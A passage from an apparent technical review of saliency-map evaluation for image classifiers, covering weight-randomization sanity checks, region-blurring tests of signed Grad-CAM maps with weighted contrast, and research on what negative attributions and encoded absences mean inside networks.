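Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that changing a network's weights should affect its explanations. They object to ranking methods by how much the maps change. One reason is that noise gets an excellent score. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated random pictures have a covariance of about zero, so this factor almost vanishes. A method that drew a new random picture each time would pass easily. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

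A faithful map may also stay similar when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so it should stay dark in the map. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, as it should when the output has barely changed.

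Large activations also tend to remain influential after the weights are randomized, so bright regions can stay bright. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and centred on zero, and the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

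Zheng and colleagues tested whether large activations explain why guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule are so insensitive. They computed one map from the largest 10% of a layer's activations and another from the smallest 10% of those above zero. For the upper layers of VGG-16, the two maps were practically the same, so the size of the activations doesn't seem to be the main reason.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the task. It used pictures made of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map in a random one, so it passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network learned to detect. But training on a different task changes the filters in every layer, so passing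 doesn't show that the map depends on the class scores at the top.

Most of these objections are weaker against the class test. Explaining a different class leaves the network and all its activations unchanged, so the test involves no implausible random network. Some similarity is still legitimate, since the lake should be dark for every class, but that can't explain why the correlation rises from 0.44 to 0.99 when the only change is to block negative gradients. Noise might explain some of this gap, because noisy gradient maps correlate less. It can't explain Grad-CAM's results in the pointing game, because a random map would do no better in the ordinary version than in the restricted one.

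Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a pass-or-fail test and comparing signed maps instead of absolute values. The conclusion about positive-only propagation still holds under both restrictions, but randomization could not then be used to rank the methods that pass.

### Newer networks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test's cascade on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets each patch draw information from the others. Some maps kept part of their structure even when every layer was random. On ViT-B/16, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 retained an absolute rank correlation of 0.45 with the original map, the highest of the methods tested. On VGG-16, a stabilised form of the basic LRP rule retained 0.34. Both rules pass back negative contributions, so keeping the sign doesn't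 guarantee that a map will change completely when the weights are randomised.

The same paper compares the routes that relevance takes through the network to the pixels. Under the cascade, these routes differed from the originals about as much as the routes of two fully random networks differ from each other, even where the maps remained similar. The information was lost when many routes were added up into a single number per pixel. Users see only these sums, so the finding is not a defense of the maps.

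*qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with a built-in heat map, whose randomization test gave different results depending on the similarity measure. After full randomization, the map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. But the rank correlation between patches had become negative, and the brightest 10% of patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values always have a fairly high cosine similarity, even when their brightest regions differ. For example, the maps (5, 6, 5) and (5, 5, 6) score 0.99. This problem affects the measurements of Sixt and colleagues much less, because their random starting values included negative numbers.

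Other recent results are more favourable. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested ResNets, DenseNets and pretrained vision transformers, and reports that randomizing layers changed the maps moderately to strongly across methods. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) found that randomizing the attention layers of the transformer DeiT-small destroyed the maps produced by the paper's own method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found little similarity between the maps of its own transformer before and after randomization.

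Passing weight-randomization tests is useful, but it doesn't establish that a method is sensitive to the class being explained. Randomizing a transformer's weights changes the features it extracts from the image, but choosing another class doesn't. A map that only displayed those features would therefore pass the weight test and still look the same for every class.

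## Tests that keep or remove regions of the image

A heat map can change with the class and still give a region the wrong sign, so researchers check the sign by altering the image. If a region counts against a class, blurring it should make the class more probable, and blurring everything else should make the class less probable. Wang and Wang ran this test on signed Grad-CAM maps with and without weighted contrast, which subtracts the attributions of the other classes.

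### How the test works

For each photograph, Wang and Wang computed one map for the top class and one for the runner-up. They made two new pictures from each map, one with only the positive regions and one with only the negative regions. Few positions in a signed map are exactly zero, so keeping the positive regions is practically the same as removing the negative ones.

They then compared the scores of the two classes on each new picture. If S(1) is the score of the original top class and S(2) that of the runner-up, the runner-up's relative probability is

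exp(S(2)) / (exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)))

This measure ignores all other classes, so the relative probabilities of the two classes always add up to 1.

In the husky example, "husky" is the runner-up, with a relative probability of 0.27. If blurring a region simply removes its contribution, keeping only the head and collar gives scores of 8 for "husky" and 3 for "wolf", which raises the relative probability of "husky" to 0.99. Keeping only the snow gives scores of −5 and 1, which lowers it to 0.002. Blurring everything leaves both scores at 0, so the relative probability is 0.5.

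Such a result can't be guaranteed from the ordinary husky map alone, because it also depends on the wolf score. If the snow had contributed −7 to "wolf", the model would give "husky" a relative probability of 0.88 on a picture of the snow alone, even though the snow is negative on the husky map.

Wang and Wang used five datasets with classes that are easy to confuse: 200 kinds of birds, 100 of aircraft, 101 of food, 102 of flowers and 196 of cars. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. They included only images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, so that there was a plausible alternative. They tried three ways of filling the removed regions: blurring them, setting their pixels to zero, and replacing them with the average colour.

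### The birds dataset

The table shows the average relative probability of each class with Grad-CAM maps and blurring.

| Class | Original picture | Positive regions kept, ordinary map | Positive regions kept, weighted contrast | Negative regions kept, ordinary map | Negative regions kept, weighted contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top class | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
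| Runner-up | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |

With weighted contrast, the runner-up class overtook the top class when only its positive regions were kept, and fell further behind when only its negative regions were kept. With the ordinary map, the runner-up's relative probability rose to about the same value in both cases. Keeping only its negative regions should have lowered that probability, but raised it from 0.290 to 0.418.

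An ordinary map failed on the fulmar photograph mentioned earlier. Blurring the negative regions of the ordinary albatross map should have made "black-footed albatross" more probable, but its probability fell from 22% to below 5%, while "northern fulmar" rose from 73% to 95%. The blurring left the bird visible, and the bird supported "fulmar" more than "albatross". When Wang and Wang blurred the negative regions of the weighted map instead, "albatross" rose above 80%.

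### How much lost information explains

Blurring also destroys information. If nothing in the new picture distinguished the two species, both classes should average about 0.5. Lost information alone would therefore raise the runner-up from 0.290 and lower the top class from 0.710, but neither would pass 0.5.

Both of the runner-up's results with the ordinary map, 0.406 and 0.418, lie between the starting value of 0.290 and 0.5, so lost information could account for them. It can't account for the results with weighted contrast, 0.776 and 0.137, which fall outside that range.

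This also makes 0.5 a better standard than the starting value for judging the negative regions. By that standard, each class's negative regions counted slightly against it, leaving the runner-up at 0.418 and the top class at 0.440. The ordinary maps were therefore not entirely wrong about their negative regions, but those regions contained little evidence about which of the two species was in the picture. The runner-up's map was worse about its positive regions, which left the runner-up at 0.406 and so favoured the top class.

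The 0.5 is an assumption, because the published table has no entry for a completely blurred picture. A result from a replication by Eriksson and colleagues supports it. They also ran the test on images whose runner-up class had a probability below 0.1. When only the negative regions of the ordinary map remained, the top class's probability fell from 0.985 to 0.442 on these images and from 0.712 to 0.428 on images with close rivals. One would expect such similar final values, despite the very different starting values, if the remaining regions contained little information about either class.

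### The other four datasets

The bird dataset was the least favourable of the five for ordinary Grad-CAM. The next table gives the runner-up's relative probability on all five, again with blurring.

| Dataset | Original picture | Positive kept, ordinary | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, ordinary | Negative kept, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
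| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

On every dataset, the negative regions of the ordinary map raised the runner-up's value, but it stayed below 0.5. On the last four datasets, the positive regions raised it above 0.5. The sign in an ordinary map was therefore informative on these datasets, but much less so than with weighted contrast.

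Removing the negative regions of the top class's ordinary map raised that class's relative probability on all five datasets, from 0.710 to 0.752 for birds and from 0.714 to 0.828 for food. Losing information would have lowered it. The regions that Grad-CAM's ReLU hides had therefore been lowering the top class's probability relative to its closest rival, which is consistent with the Grad-CAM paper's account of counterfactual maps.

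### The replication

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on the birds dataset. They had to reconstruct several details because the original paper doesn't link to code or mention that its VGG-16 used batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network. They also found an error in the published equations, but it concerns how far pixels may change in the gradient experiment, so it doesn't affect the blurring test.

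They made one important change to the test by altering the same number of pixels for the ordinary and the weighted maps. Otherwise, a map with large negative areas would leave more of the picture intact in one condition than in the other, whether or not its signs were right. This mattered because their ordinary Grad-CAM maps had large negative areas.

The results were similar to the original ones, and weighted contrast kept its large advantage. The runner-up started at 0.288. With the ordinary map, keeping its positive regions gave 0.461 and keeping its negative regions gave 0.402. With weighted contrast, the figures were 0.759 and 0.199. The ordinary map's positive regions now did slightly better than its negative ones, so the reversed order in the original bird results may not be reliable.

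Eriksson and colleagues also tested XGradCAM, which gives gradients more weight where the feature map is more active. After they removed its ReLU, the ordinary version gave 0.504 for the runner-up's positive regions and 0.393 for its negative regions. With weighted contrast, the figures were 0.785 and 0.169. They could not run the test on their modified FullGrad because its maps were all negative, which left no positive regions to keep.

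For vision transformers, the maps were judged by eye. Most Grad-CAM maps for a transformer fine-tuned on the food dataset seemed unrelated to the image, probably because attention mixes information from distant patches. The few good examples came from layers selected for those images. A second method, which traces attention back through the layers and weights it by gradients, highlighted rice for one class and noodles for another. Weighted contrast made the difference clearer when the two classes had similar probabilities. These examples show that contrast can work for transformers, but they don't show that the negative regions have the predicted effect.

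Eriksson and colleagues object that the gradient experiment favours weighted contrast because it measures probabilities, and they make the same objection to the blurring test. The objection seems weaker there. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas blurring a large part of a photograph is a big change, so the weighted maps could have failed the test.

### Removing the most highlighted pixels

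In most removal tests, researchers delete the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the probability of the class falls. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* (2026) points out that standard tests of this kind give high scores to maps that find positive regions. They can hardly penalise clipping, because it leaves the order of the positive pixels unchanged. A clipped map gives a different result from a signed one only once the test reaches the pixels that clipping set to zero.

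Williamson and colleagues used such a test on CASE, their method for removing what a class shares with the classes it is often confused with. They deleted the top 5% of pixels from correctly classified images and recorded the average drop in the predicted class's probability. The table compares CASE with three other methods, including Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by the network's class score when that map is used to mask the image.

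| Network | CASE | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | Score-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.169 | 0.206 |
| DenseNet | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| ResNet | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.135 |
| VGG | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.154 | 0.147 |

CASE did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any network. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text reports that Grad-CAM++ did too, but its table gives Grad-CAM++ a drop of only 0.102, which is significantly worse than CASE's.

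Williamson and colleagues suggest that the regions that distinguish a class don't always affect its probability the most. The three-class version of the husky example shows how this can happen. The head adds 6 to both "husky" and "wolf" but only 2 to "fox". Removing it doesn't change the gap between "husky" and "wolf", but the probability of "wolf" falls from 58% to 5% because "fox" overtakes both. A method that correctly ignores the head when comparing "husky" with "wolf" would therefore score lower. CASE also ends with a ReLU, so these results provide no evidence about negative regions.

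Li and colleagues tested DiffCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by removing the top 25%, 50% and 75% of pixels and filling each gap with the average of the neighbouring pixels. They describe its results on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as competitive with those of other methods. This is some evidence that the regions DiffCAM highlights matter to the classifier, which isn't obvious for a method that ignores the classifier's final weights. But the test removed only the pixels with the highest values, so it did not examine whether low values in a DiffCAM map count against a class.

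For contrastive maps, it makes more sense to measure the probabilities of both classes. Zhang (2024) describes the score P(cello) × (1 − P(violin)) for a map meant to show why an image looks more like a cello than a violin. Deleting the highlighted pixels should lower P(cello) and raise P(violin), and both changes lower the score. On 10,000 ImageNet images, a method that contrasts the top classes with one another produced the lowest scores, whether it was built on Grad-CAM or on RISE, which uses random masks.

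Removing pixels from the bottom of the ranking can test negative values. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, did this for BiCAM, a method that produces signed maps for vision transformers and never clips them. They removed an image's 196 patches one at a time, once from the lowest attribution upwards and once from the highest downwards. Performance should fall more slowly when the lowest patches go first, so they took the area under that performance curve and subtracted the area under the other.

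BiCAM scored 0.382 on ImageNet, compared with 0.369 for AG-CAM, the best method without negative values. On pictures with several objects, BiCAM scored 0.463 to AG-CAM's 0.427 on PASCAL VOC, and 0.441 to 0.414 on COCO. BiCAM's advantage on ImageNet came entirely from the test that removes the lowest-ranked patches first, which is where negative values should help, but its advantage on the other two datasets came mostly from removing the highest-ranked patches first.

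These scores don't isolate the effect of keeping negative values, because BiCAM also combines layers differently and smooths the attention values. Changing only the amount of smoothing moved its PASCAL VOC score between 0.447 and 0.490, a wider range than its lead over AG-CAM. Comparing BiCAM's maps with the same maps after setting their negative values to zero would isolate the effect.

*Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* proposes masking positive, negative and neutral regions separately. Masking positive regions should lower the class probability, masking negative regions should raise it, and masking neutral regions should have little effect. Because the maps have no signs, the paper treats values above 0.5 as positive, values from 0.1 to 0.5 as negative and anything lower as neutral, although clipping sets both negative and neutral regions to zero.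 Its tests suggest that in CAM maps, negative contributions dominate where values lie between 0.1 and 0.2. If that is right, a faintly highlighted area can count against the class, even though users would probably read it as weak support.

### What replaces the removed pixels

All these tests make two assumptions that are not quite true, namely that the altered picture lacks the removed information and that it is otherwise a fair input for the network. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that tells black cats from white ones. Setting pixels to zero usually turns them black, which could make the network more confident that a cat is black, even if those pixels had shown the cat's black fur. Blurring leaves rough shapes and colours that may still help to identify the object.

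The choice of filling can change the direction of a result. Wang and Wang also tested Linear Approximation, which multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position. On the flower dataset, keeping the positive regions of its ordinary map raised the top class from 0.715 to 0.778 when they blurred the rest, but lowered it to 0.700 when they set the rest to zero. Most of their Grad-CAM results depended less on the filling. For example, for the runner-up class on the bird dataset, keeping the negative regions of the ordinary map gave 0.418 with blurring, 0.416 with zeros and 0.409 with the average colour.

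All of the fillings produce pictures unlike any in the training data, so agreement between them is only partly reassuring. Zhu and colleagues report that the probability of a class sometimes rises when a test deletes important features, and they attribute this to the network behaving unstably on unfamiliar inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) found that networks systematically give unreliable probabilities for pictures altered in these ways. Small differences between methods, such as those in the CASE table, are therefore hard to interpret, but the larger gap between 0.418 and 0.137 is less likely to be an artefact.

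Zhu and colleagues propose filling the gaps with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic image content step by step. The kept pixels stay fixed. Each later step also adjusts the filling to lower the probability of the explained class, so that the model doesn't regenerate the object. This makes sense for testing whether the kept pixels support a class, but it is risky for testing negative regions because the filling itself could become evidence against the class.

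Removal tests can disagree with gradient-based maps even if the removed region is filled perfectly. Su and Luo note that a negative value in their maps means that a tiny increase in a feature would lower the class score, not that the score would rise if the feature were absent. Suppose a score depends on the amount of snow, s, as 4s − s². At s = 3 the score is 3 and its slope is −2, so adding a little snow would lower the score, and a gradient-based map marks the snow as negative. But removing all the snow would also lower the score, to 0. Both results are correct because they measure the effects of different changes in the amount of snow.

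## Studies of what negative contributions mean inside networks

A negative value in a heat map can mean different things, depending on how the method computed it. As the last snow example showed, a feature can have a negative gradient even though removing it would lower the score. Ancona and colleagues call a gradient a local attribution, and a feature's contribution compared with its absence a global one. Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

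C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into x₂. But if the person has invested $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, then x₁ contributes $105,000 to the final capital and x₂ only $10,000.

A pixel's gradient and its contribution can also differ in sign because programmers rescale pixels before feeding them to a network. For handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues used −1 for the black background and 1 for the pen stroke. If the gradient at a background pixel is −0.5, brightening the pixel would lower the class score. Multiplying that gradient by the pixel's value of −1 gives a contribution of +0.5, so the pixel's darkness supports the class even though its gradient is negative.

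A contribution also depends on a baseline, an input that stands for missing information. In a linear model, a pixel's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. If black is 0 and white is 1, a grey pixel with a value of 0.4 and a weight of 2 gets +0.8 against a black baseline and −1.2 against a white one. Each number is correct for its baseline. Ancona and colleagues call the usual baseline of zero reasonable but arbitrary, and point out that a network processes a missing pixel in the same way as one that happens to have the baseline value. The shift argument applies even with a fixed baseline, so a single-class attribution can change sign while the predictions stay the same.

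### Negative scores on data with known logic

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested several ways of reading negative scores on artificial data. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 datasets whose labels follow from logic gates. An AND gate is true if all its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate, in their version, if exactly one is. Other inputs had no effect on the label, so any input needed to work out the label should score higher than all of them.

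They handled negative scores in three ways: leaving them unchanged, so that any negative score counts as less relevant than a positive one; setting them to zero; or taking their absolute value. For each of 14 methods, they kept the option that least often ranked a needed input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one.

| Best reading of negative scores | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| As they are | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, attention weights, SHAP-IQ, three versions of LRP for transformers |
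| As zero | Standard LRP, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, feature permutation |
| As absolute values | Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, deconvolution |

The top row is less informative than it looks because attention weights are never negative and standard Grad-CAM already sets negative values in its map to zero, so all three readings give the same result for these methods. The difference between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is also hard to interpret. Ancona and colleagues found that their attributions usually agree closely, so the two methods' negative values probably don't have different meanings. Small differences in performance may have decided which reading performed best.

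Even with the best reading, no method was reliable. Integrated Gradients made the fewest mistakes, but it still placed a needed input below an irrelevant one in 26% of cases, averaged over the classes, compared with 46% for Grad-CAM. These results come only from networks that classified the test data perfectly, so the networks' mistakes can't explain them. Many methods also scored irrelevant inputs above zero, so zero doesn't reliably separate support from opposition.

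The test measures whether a method finds the relevant inputs, not whether it gives them the right sign. An input that strongly opposes a class is also relevant, so absolute values could score higher even if every sign were correct. The study is good evidence that users can't assume negative scores mean the same thing in every method, but it doesn't show that the signs are meaningless.

### Whether only the size of a gradient matters

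Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, argue that the magnitude of a gradient shows a pixel's importance, whether the gradient is positive or negative. They found three views of negative gradients in earlier work. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation discard them as unrelated to the class. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, lets the user decide whether to keep them, because the right choice depends on the data. Other researchers hold that negative gradients form around the important features and add information that positive gradients lack.

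Their own method makes 20 noisy copies of the image, takes the absolute value of every gradient and averages the results. It then dims the pixels whose gradients varied least across the copies, on the theory that the gradients of important pixels swing between negative and positive.

Huang and Liu's ablation on five older gradient methods is more useful for judging the sign. They kept only the positive gradients, only the negative ones, or the absolute values, and divided each result by the unmodified method's result. In the insertion test, they added pixels to an empty image in order of importance and measured the probability of the class, so higher is better. In the deletion test, they removed pixels in the same order, so lower is better.

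| Gradients used | Insertion: objects, skin lesions, places | Deletion: objects, skin lesions, places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive only | 1.05, 1.00, 1.10 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.89 |
| Negative only | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 1.08, 1.02, 1.11 |
| Absolute values | 1.11, 1.01, 1.12 | 1.05, 0.98, 1.03 |

Absolute values did best on all three insertion tests and positive gradients on all three deletion tests, so neither treatment is clearly better. Surprisingly, maps made only from negative gradients were just 2% worse than the originals at insertion. If negative gradients marked evidence against the class, adding those pixels first should have worked badly. Negative gradients seem to lie largely on the same features as positive ones. This is plausible because an edge-detecting filter has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so an outline that supports the class can produce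 gradients of both signs.

Huang and Liu also introduce a measure that multiplies the network's confidence in the highlighted pixels by the share of the map's total value that those pixels contain. On this measure, negative gradients alone beat the original maps by 34% for objects and 73% for places. Maps score higher on it when they concentrate their values in few pixels, and discarding half of the gradients can cause this on its own, so the higher scores probably don't reflect better information.

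Someone who only wants to find influential pixels therefore loses little by ignoring the sign of the gradient. But the experiment concerns the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, so it doesn't show that the sign is equally unimportant when a method measures the contribution of a whole region.

### Evidence that some negative contributions are real

For contributions, Ancona and colleagues tested the sign more directly. They set a random group of n input features to zero and compared the resulting change in the class score with the sum of the group's attributions. An attribution method satisfies a property they call Sensitivity-n if the two are equal for every group of that size:

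Σ Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x without the group), where the sum runs over the features in the group.

They measured the correlation between the two sides for 100 random groups of each size, on 1,000 samples from each of several datasets, including handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. For at least some group sizes, the correlation was close to 1. Because all the methods they tested give signed attributions, they concluded that inputs can contain negative evidence and that these methods can report it correctly. A high correlation doesn't prove that every negative sign was right, but when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels from a digit, the class score rose, as it should if those pixels counted against the class. They base their objection to deep Taylor decomposition on these results.

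The results were worse for Inception v3, where all the gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong and produced maps full of fine-grained noise.

Ancona and colleagues also proved that the methods they studied can satisfy Sensitivity-n for all group sizes only if the model is linear. For example, if removing either of two features raises the score by 1 but removing both lowers it by 1, the single removals require attributions of −1 each, which sum to −2, while the joint removal requires a sum of +1. Whether such a feature counts for or against the class depends on whether the other is present, so a single number can't describe its effect.

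*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) discusses a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, that ResNet-50 classified as a goldfinch. The paper's method measures the contributions of concepts such as colours and body parts by masking the feature maps most closely linked to each concept and recording the change in the class probability. "Yellow", a typical colour of goldfinches, had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow parts of the picture, the network classified the bird correctly.

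This is only one example. Because the method measures probabilities, the yellow could have lowered the score for "indigo bunting", raised the score for "goldfinch", or both. Still, a method that kept only positive contributions would have left out the feature that caused the error. The example is consistent with the blurring tests, in which removing the negative regions of the top class's map raised that class's probability relative to the runner-up's.

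### Positive and negative contributions at different depths

Negative gradients at the pixels look largely like a by-product of edges, while removing whole regions with negative contributions can have the predicted effect. One possible reason is that the sign becomes more meaningful in later layers. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied the contributions of hidden neurons in ResNet-50. For all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, they used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each activation contributed to the highest class score. They then added up the positive and the negative contributions of each channel separately. (A channel is the part of a layer that produces one feature map.)

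In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also had large negative ones. This correlation weakened with depth, and channels in later layers tended to contribute mostly with one sign. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels may need both signs to cancel out what neighbouring edges and textures have in common. Some cells in the retina similarly respond to the centre of an area and subtract its surroundings.

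If this explanation is right, negative values in early layers largely reflect how a network computes local contrast, while those in later layers are more likely to come from separate features that count against the class. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, so its ReLU would remove the more meaningful negative values. Melander and colleagues didn't test this directly. They also explained only the highest class score, so their results don't show whether a negative contribution lowered that class's score relative to a rival's.

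Their results show that a strongly active channel can lower the score for a class. A picture of its activations would look the same whether the channel counted for or against the class.

In the second half of the study, Melander and colleagues grouped channels that often contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the groups most closely related to "black widow", greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that spider but hardly affected other classes. They discarded negative contributions for this analysis and left them to future work. The experiment shows that positive contributions are enough to find channels a class needs, but it doesn't identify the channels that lower the class's score.

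### Neurons that respond to something missing

Negative weights can be essential to what a neuron detects. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studies images that both strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same feature. Without its negative weights, the feature would respond to these images by mistake. The paper also connects inhibition with superposition, in which features share neurons so that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Superposition makes inhibition harder to interpret, because a negative weight may reflect a meaningful conflict between two features or may only prevent interference between features that share neurons.

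Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, describe what they call encoded absences. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

f(x with the concept) < f(x without the concept)

A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept must have a negative connection to whatever detects the concept, and another input that activates it when the concept is missing. For example, a neuron might receive a constant input of +4 and have a weight of −5 on the output of a snow detector. Without snow, its activation is 4. If the snow detector has an activation of 1, the total is −1, which a ReLU turns into 0.

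To demonstrate this, Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand, based on a model of how fruit flies see motion. A fly has to distinguish movement in one direction from an approaching predator, whose outline expands in several directions at once. The network receives two consecutive video frames, and its first layer detects rightward and leftward motion. One output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, and the other averages them. If each detector gives 1 when its motion is present and 0 otherwise, rightward motion alone produces outputs of 1 and 0.5, while motion in both directions produces 0 and 1.

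The first output must use the absence of leftward motion to work correctly. But when Hesse and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to this output for a purely rightward sequence, the map highlighted only the rightward motion. The inputs that activated the output most strongly also contained only rightward motion.

They then trained a network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. Every image also had between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours, whose number was unrelated to the answer. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a red and blue detector and a negative connection to a green detector. For an image without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted the pixels of other colours, which raised the score but contained no information about the answer.

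This network also shows that a negative contribution isn't always useful evidence. The output for "green pixel" had negative weights for red, although red pixels were equally common in both classes. Red pixels had negative attributions because they lowered the score, but their presence didn't make the image any less likely to contain green.

### Encoded absences in ImageNet models

Hesse and colleagues next looked for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the channel most or least. The table gives the average activation in each case, but the three networks have different scales, so their values cannot be compared with each other.

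| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch | Channels with significant inhibition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random ones did, so covering a corner or making the picture look odd doesn't fully explain the effect. In ResNet-50, inhibition was strong in the first and last blocks of layers and weaker in the middle.

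The results in the last column are not very surprising, because they come from the most inhibiting patches in the entire validation set, and almost any channel with substantial negative weights will have a few patches that inhibit it. The figures show that nearly every channel can be inhibited, but they don't measure how often this affects the classification of ordinary photographs.

In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the most important channel for each one, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the border. The prediction changed for 84% of the images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch with a dog's face can also change the prediction by adding evidence for that dog. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Inhibition alone changed some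 predictions, but most of the original effect must have come from activations that the patches raised. The restricted test may underestimate inhibition because it used the patches for only one channel.

To see what the inhibition was for, they compared the patches that activated a channel most with those that activated it least. Channels that detected features of one class were often inhibited by features of similar classes. One channel that responded to Border Collies, for instance, was inhibited by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. For each illustration, they hand-picked three of the eight patches. The full sets were more mixed, so the illustrations make the channels look more consistent than they are.

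An ImageNet classifier has to choose one label from 1,000, including many similar breeds, so a feature of one breed is a good reason to rule out another. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggested that one feature in an image rarely rules out another, since a picture of a dog may also contain a cat. That is true of the objects in a picture, but not of labels when the classifier can choose only one.

### Explaining a class on images of other classes

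Hesse and colleagues propose non-target attribution, a simple way to find encoded absences. The user computes the map for class t on images of other classes, rather than on an image of class t as usual, and looks for negative values. If the network relies on the absence of something to recognise class t, that thing will appear in some of these images and lower the score for t.

In the motion example, explaining the first output on a sequence with movement in both directions gives the leftward motion a negative value. In the other example, explaining "no green pixel" on an image with a green pixel gives that pixel a negative value. Clipping would remove both values. A user who applied standard Grad-CAM to the "husky" output on pictures of wolves would see nothing where the snow lowered the husky score.

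In a well-known collection of skin lesion images, many harmless lesions have a colourful sticking plaster next to them, and a network can learn to use the plaster as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version in which every benign training image contained an artificial colourful patch and no malignant one did. They trained one network without correction and a second with a penalty on any attribution to the patch in the map for "benign". A third network had that penalty and another on attribution to the patch in the map for "malignant" on the same images, which is a non-target attribution because these images are benign.

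| Training | Accuracy without any patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant images | Accuracy on those malignant images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty for "benign" | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty for both classes | 81% | 59% | 43% |

The penalty for "benign" stopped the network from using the patch as evidence for that class, but the patch still counted against "malignant". The signed map for "malignant" showed this as a negative area on the patch. Penalising both maps reduced the problem, and the network was as accurate on images without patches as one trained on unbiased data. A vision transformer gave similar results, although the second penalty helped less.

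Hesse and colleagues' corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. The patch still had a large effect, so the table doesn't fully support their conclusion that the strategy removes the bias. The experiment does show that a correction can miss a shortcut if it uses only the evidence for the correct class.

Non-target attribution usually takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, because it involves explaining every class on images of every other class. Hesse and colleagues therefore tried using only the ten images that contained each channel's least activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for ten random images. The chosen images were more informative, but the high value for random images also reflects noise in the method. A negative value is therefore a reason to check further, for example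 by adding the suspected concept to an image that lacks it. In their motion, green-pixel and skin-lesion examples, adding the concept produced strong negative values that were absent before.

### What a map of one image cannot show

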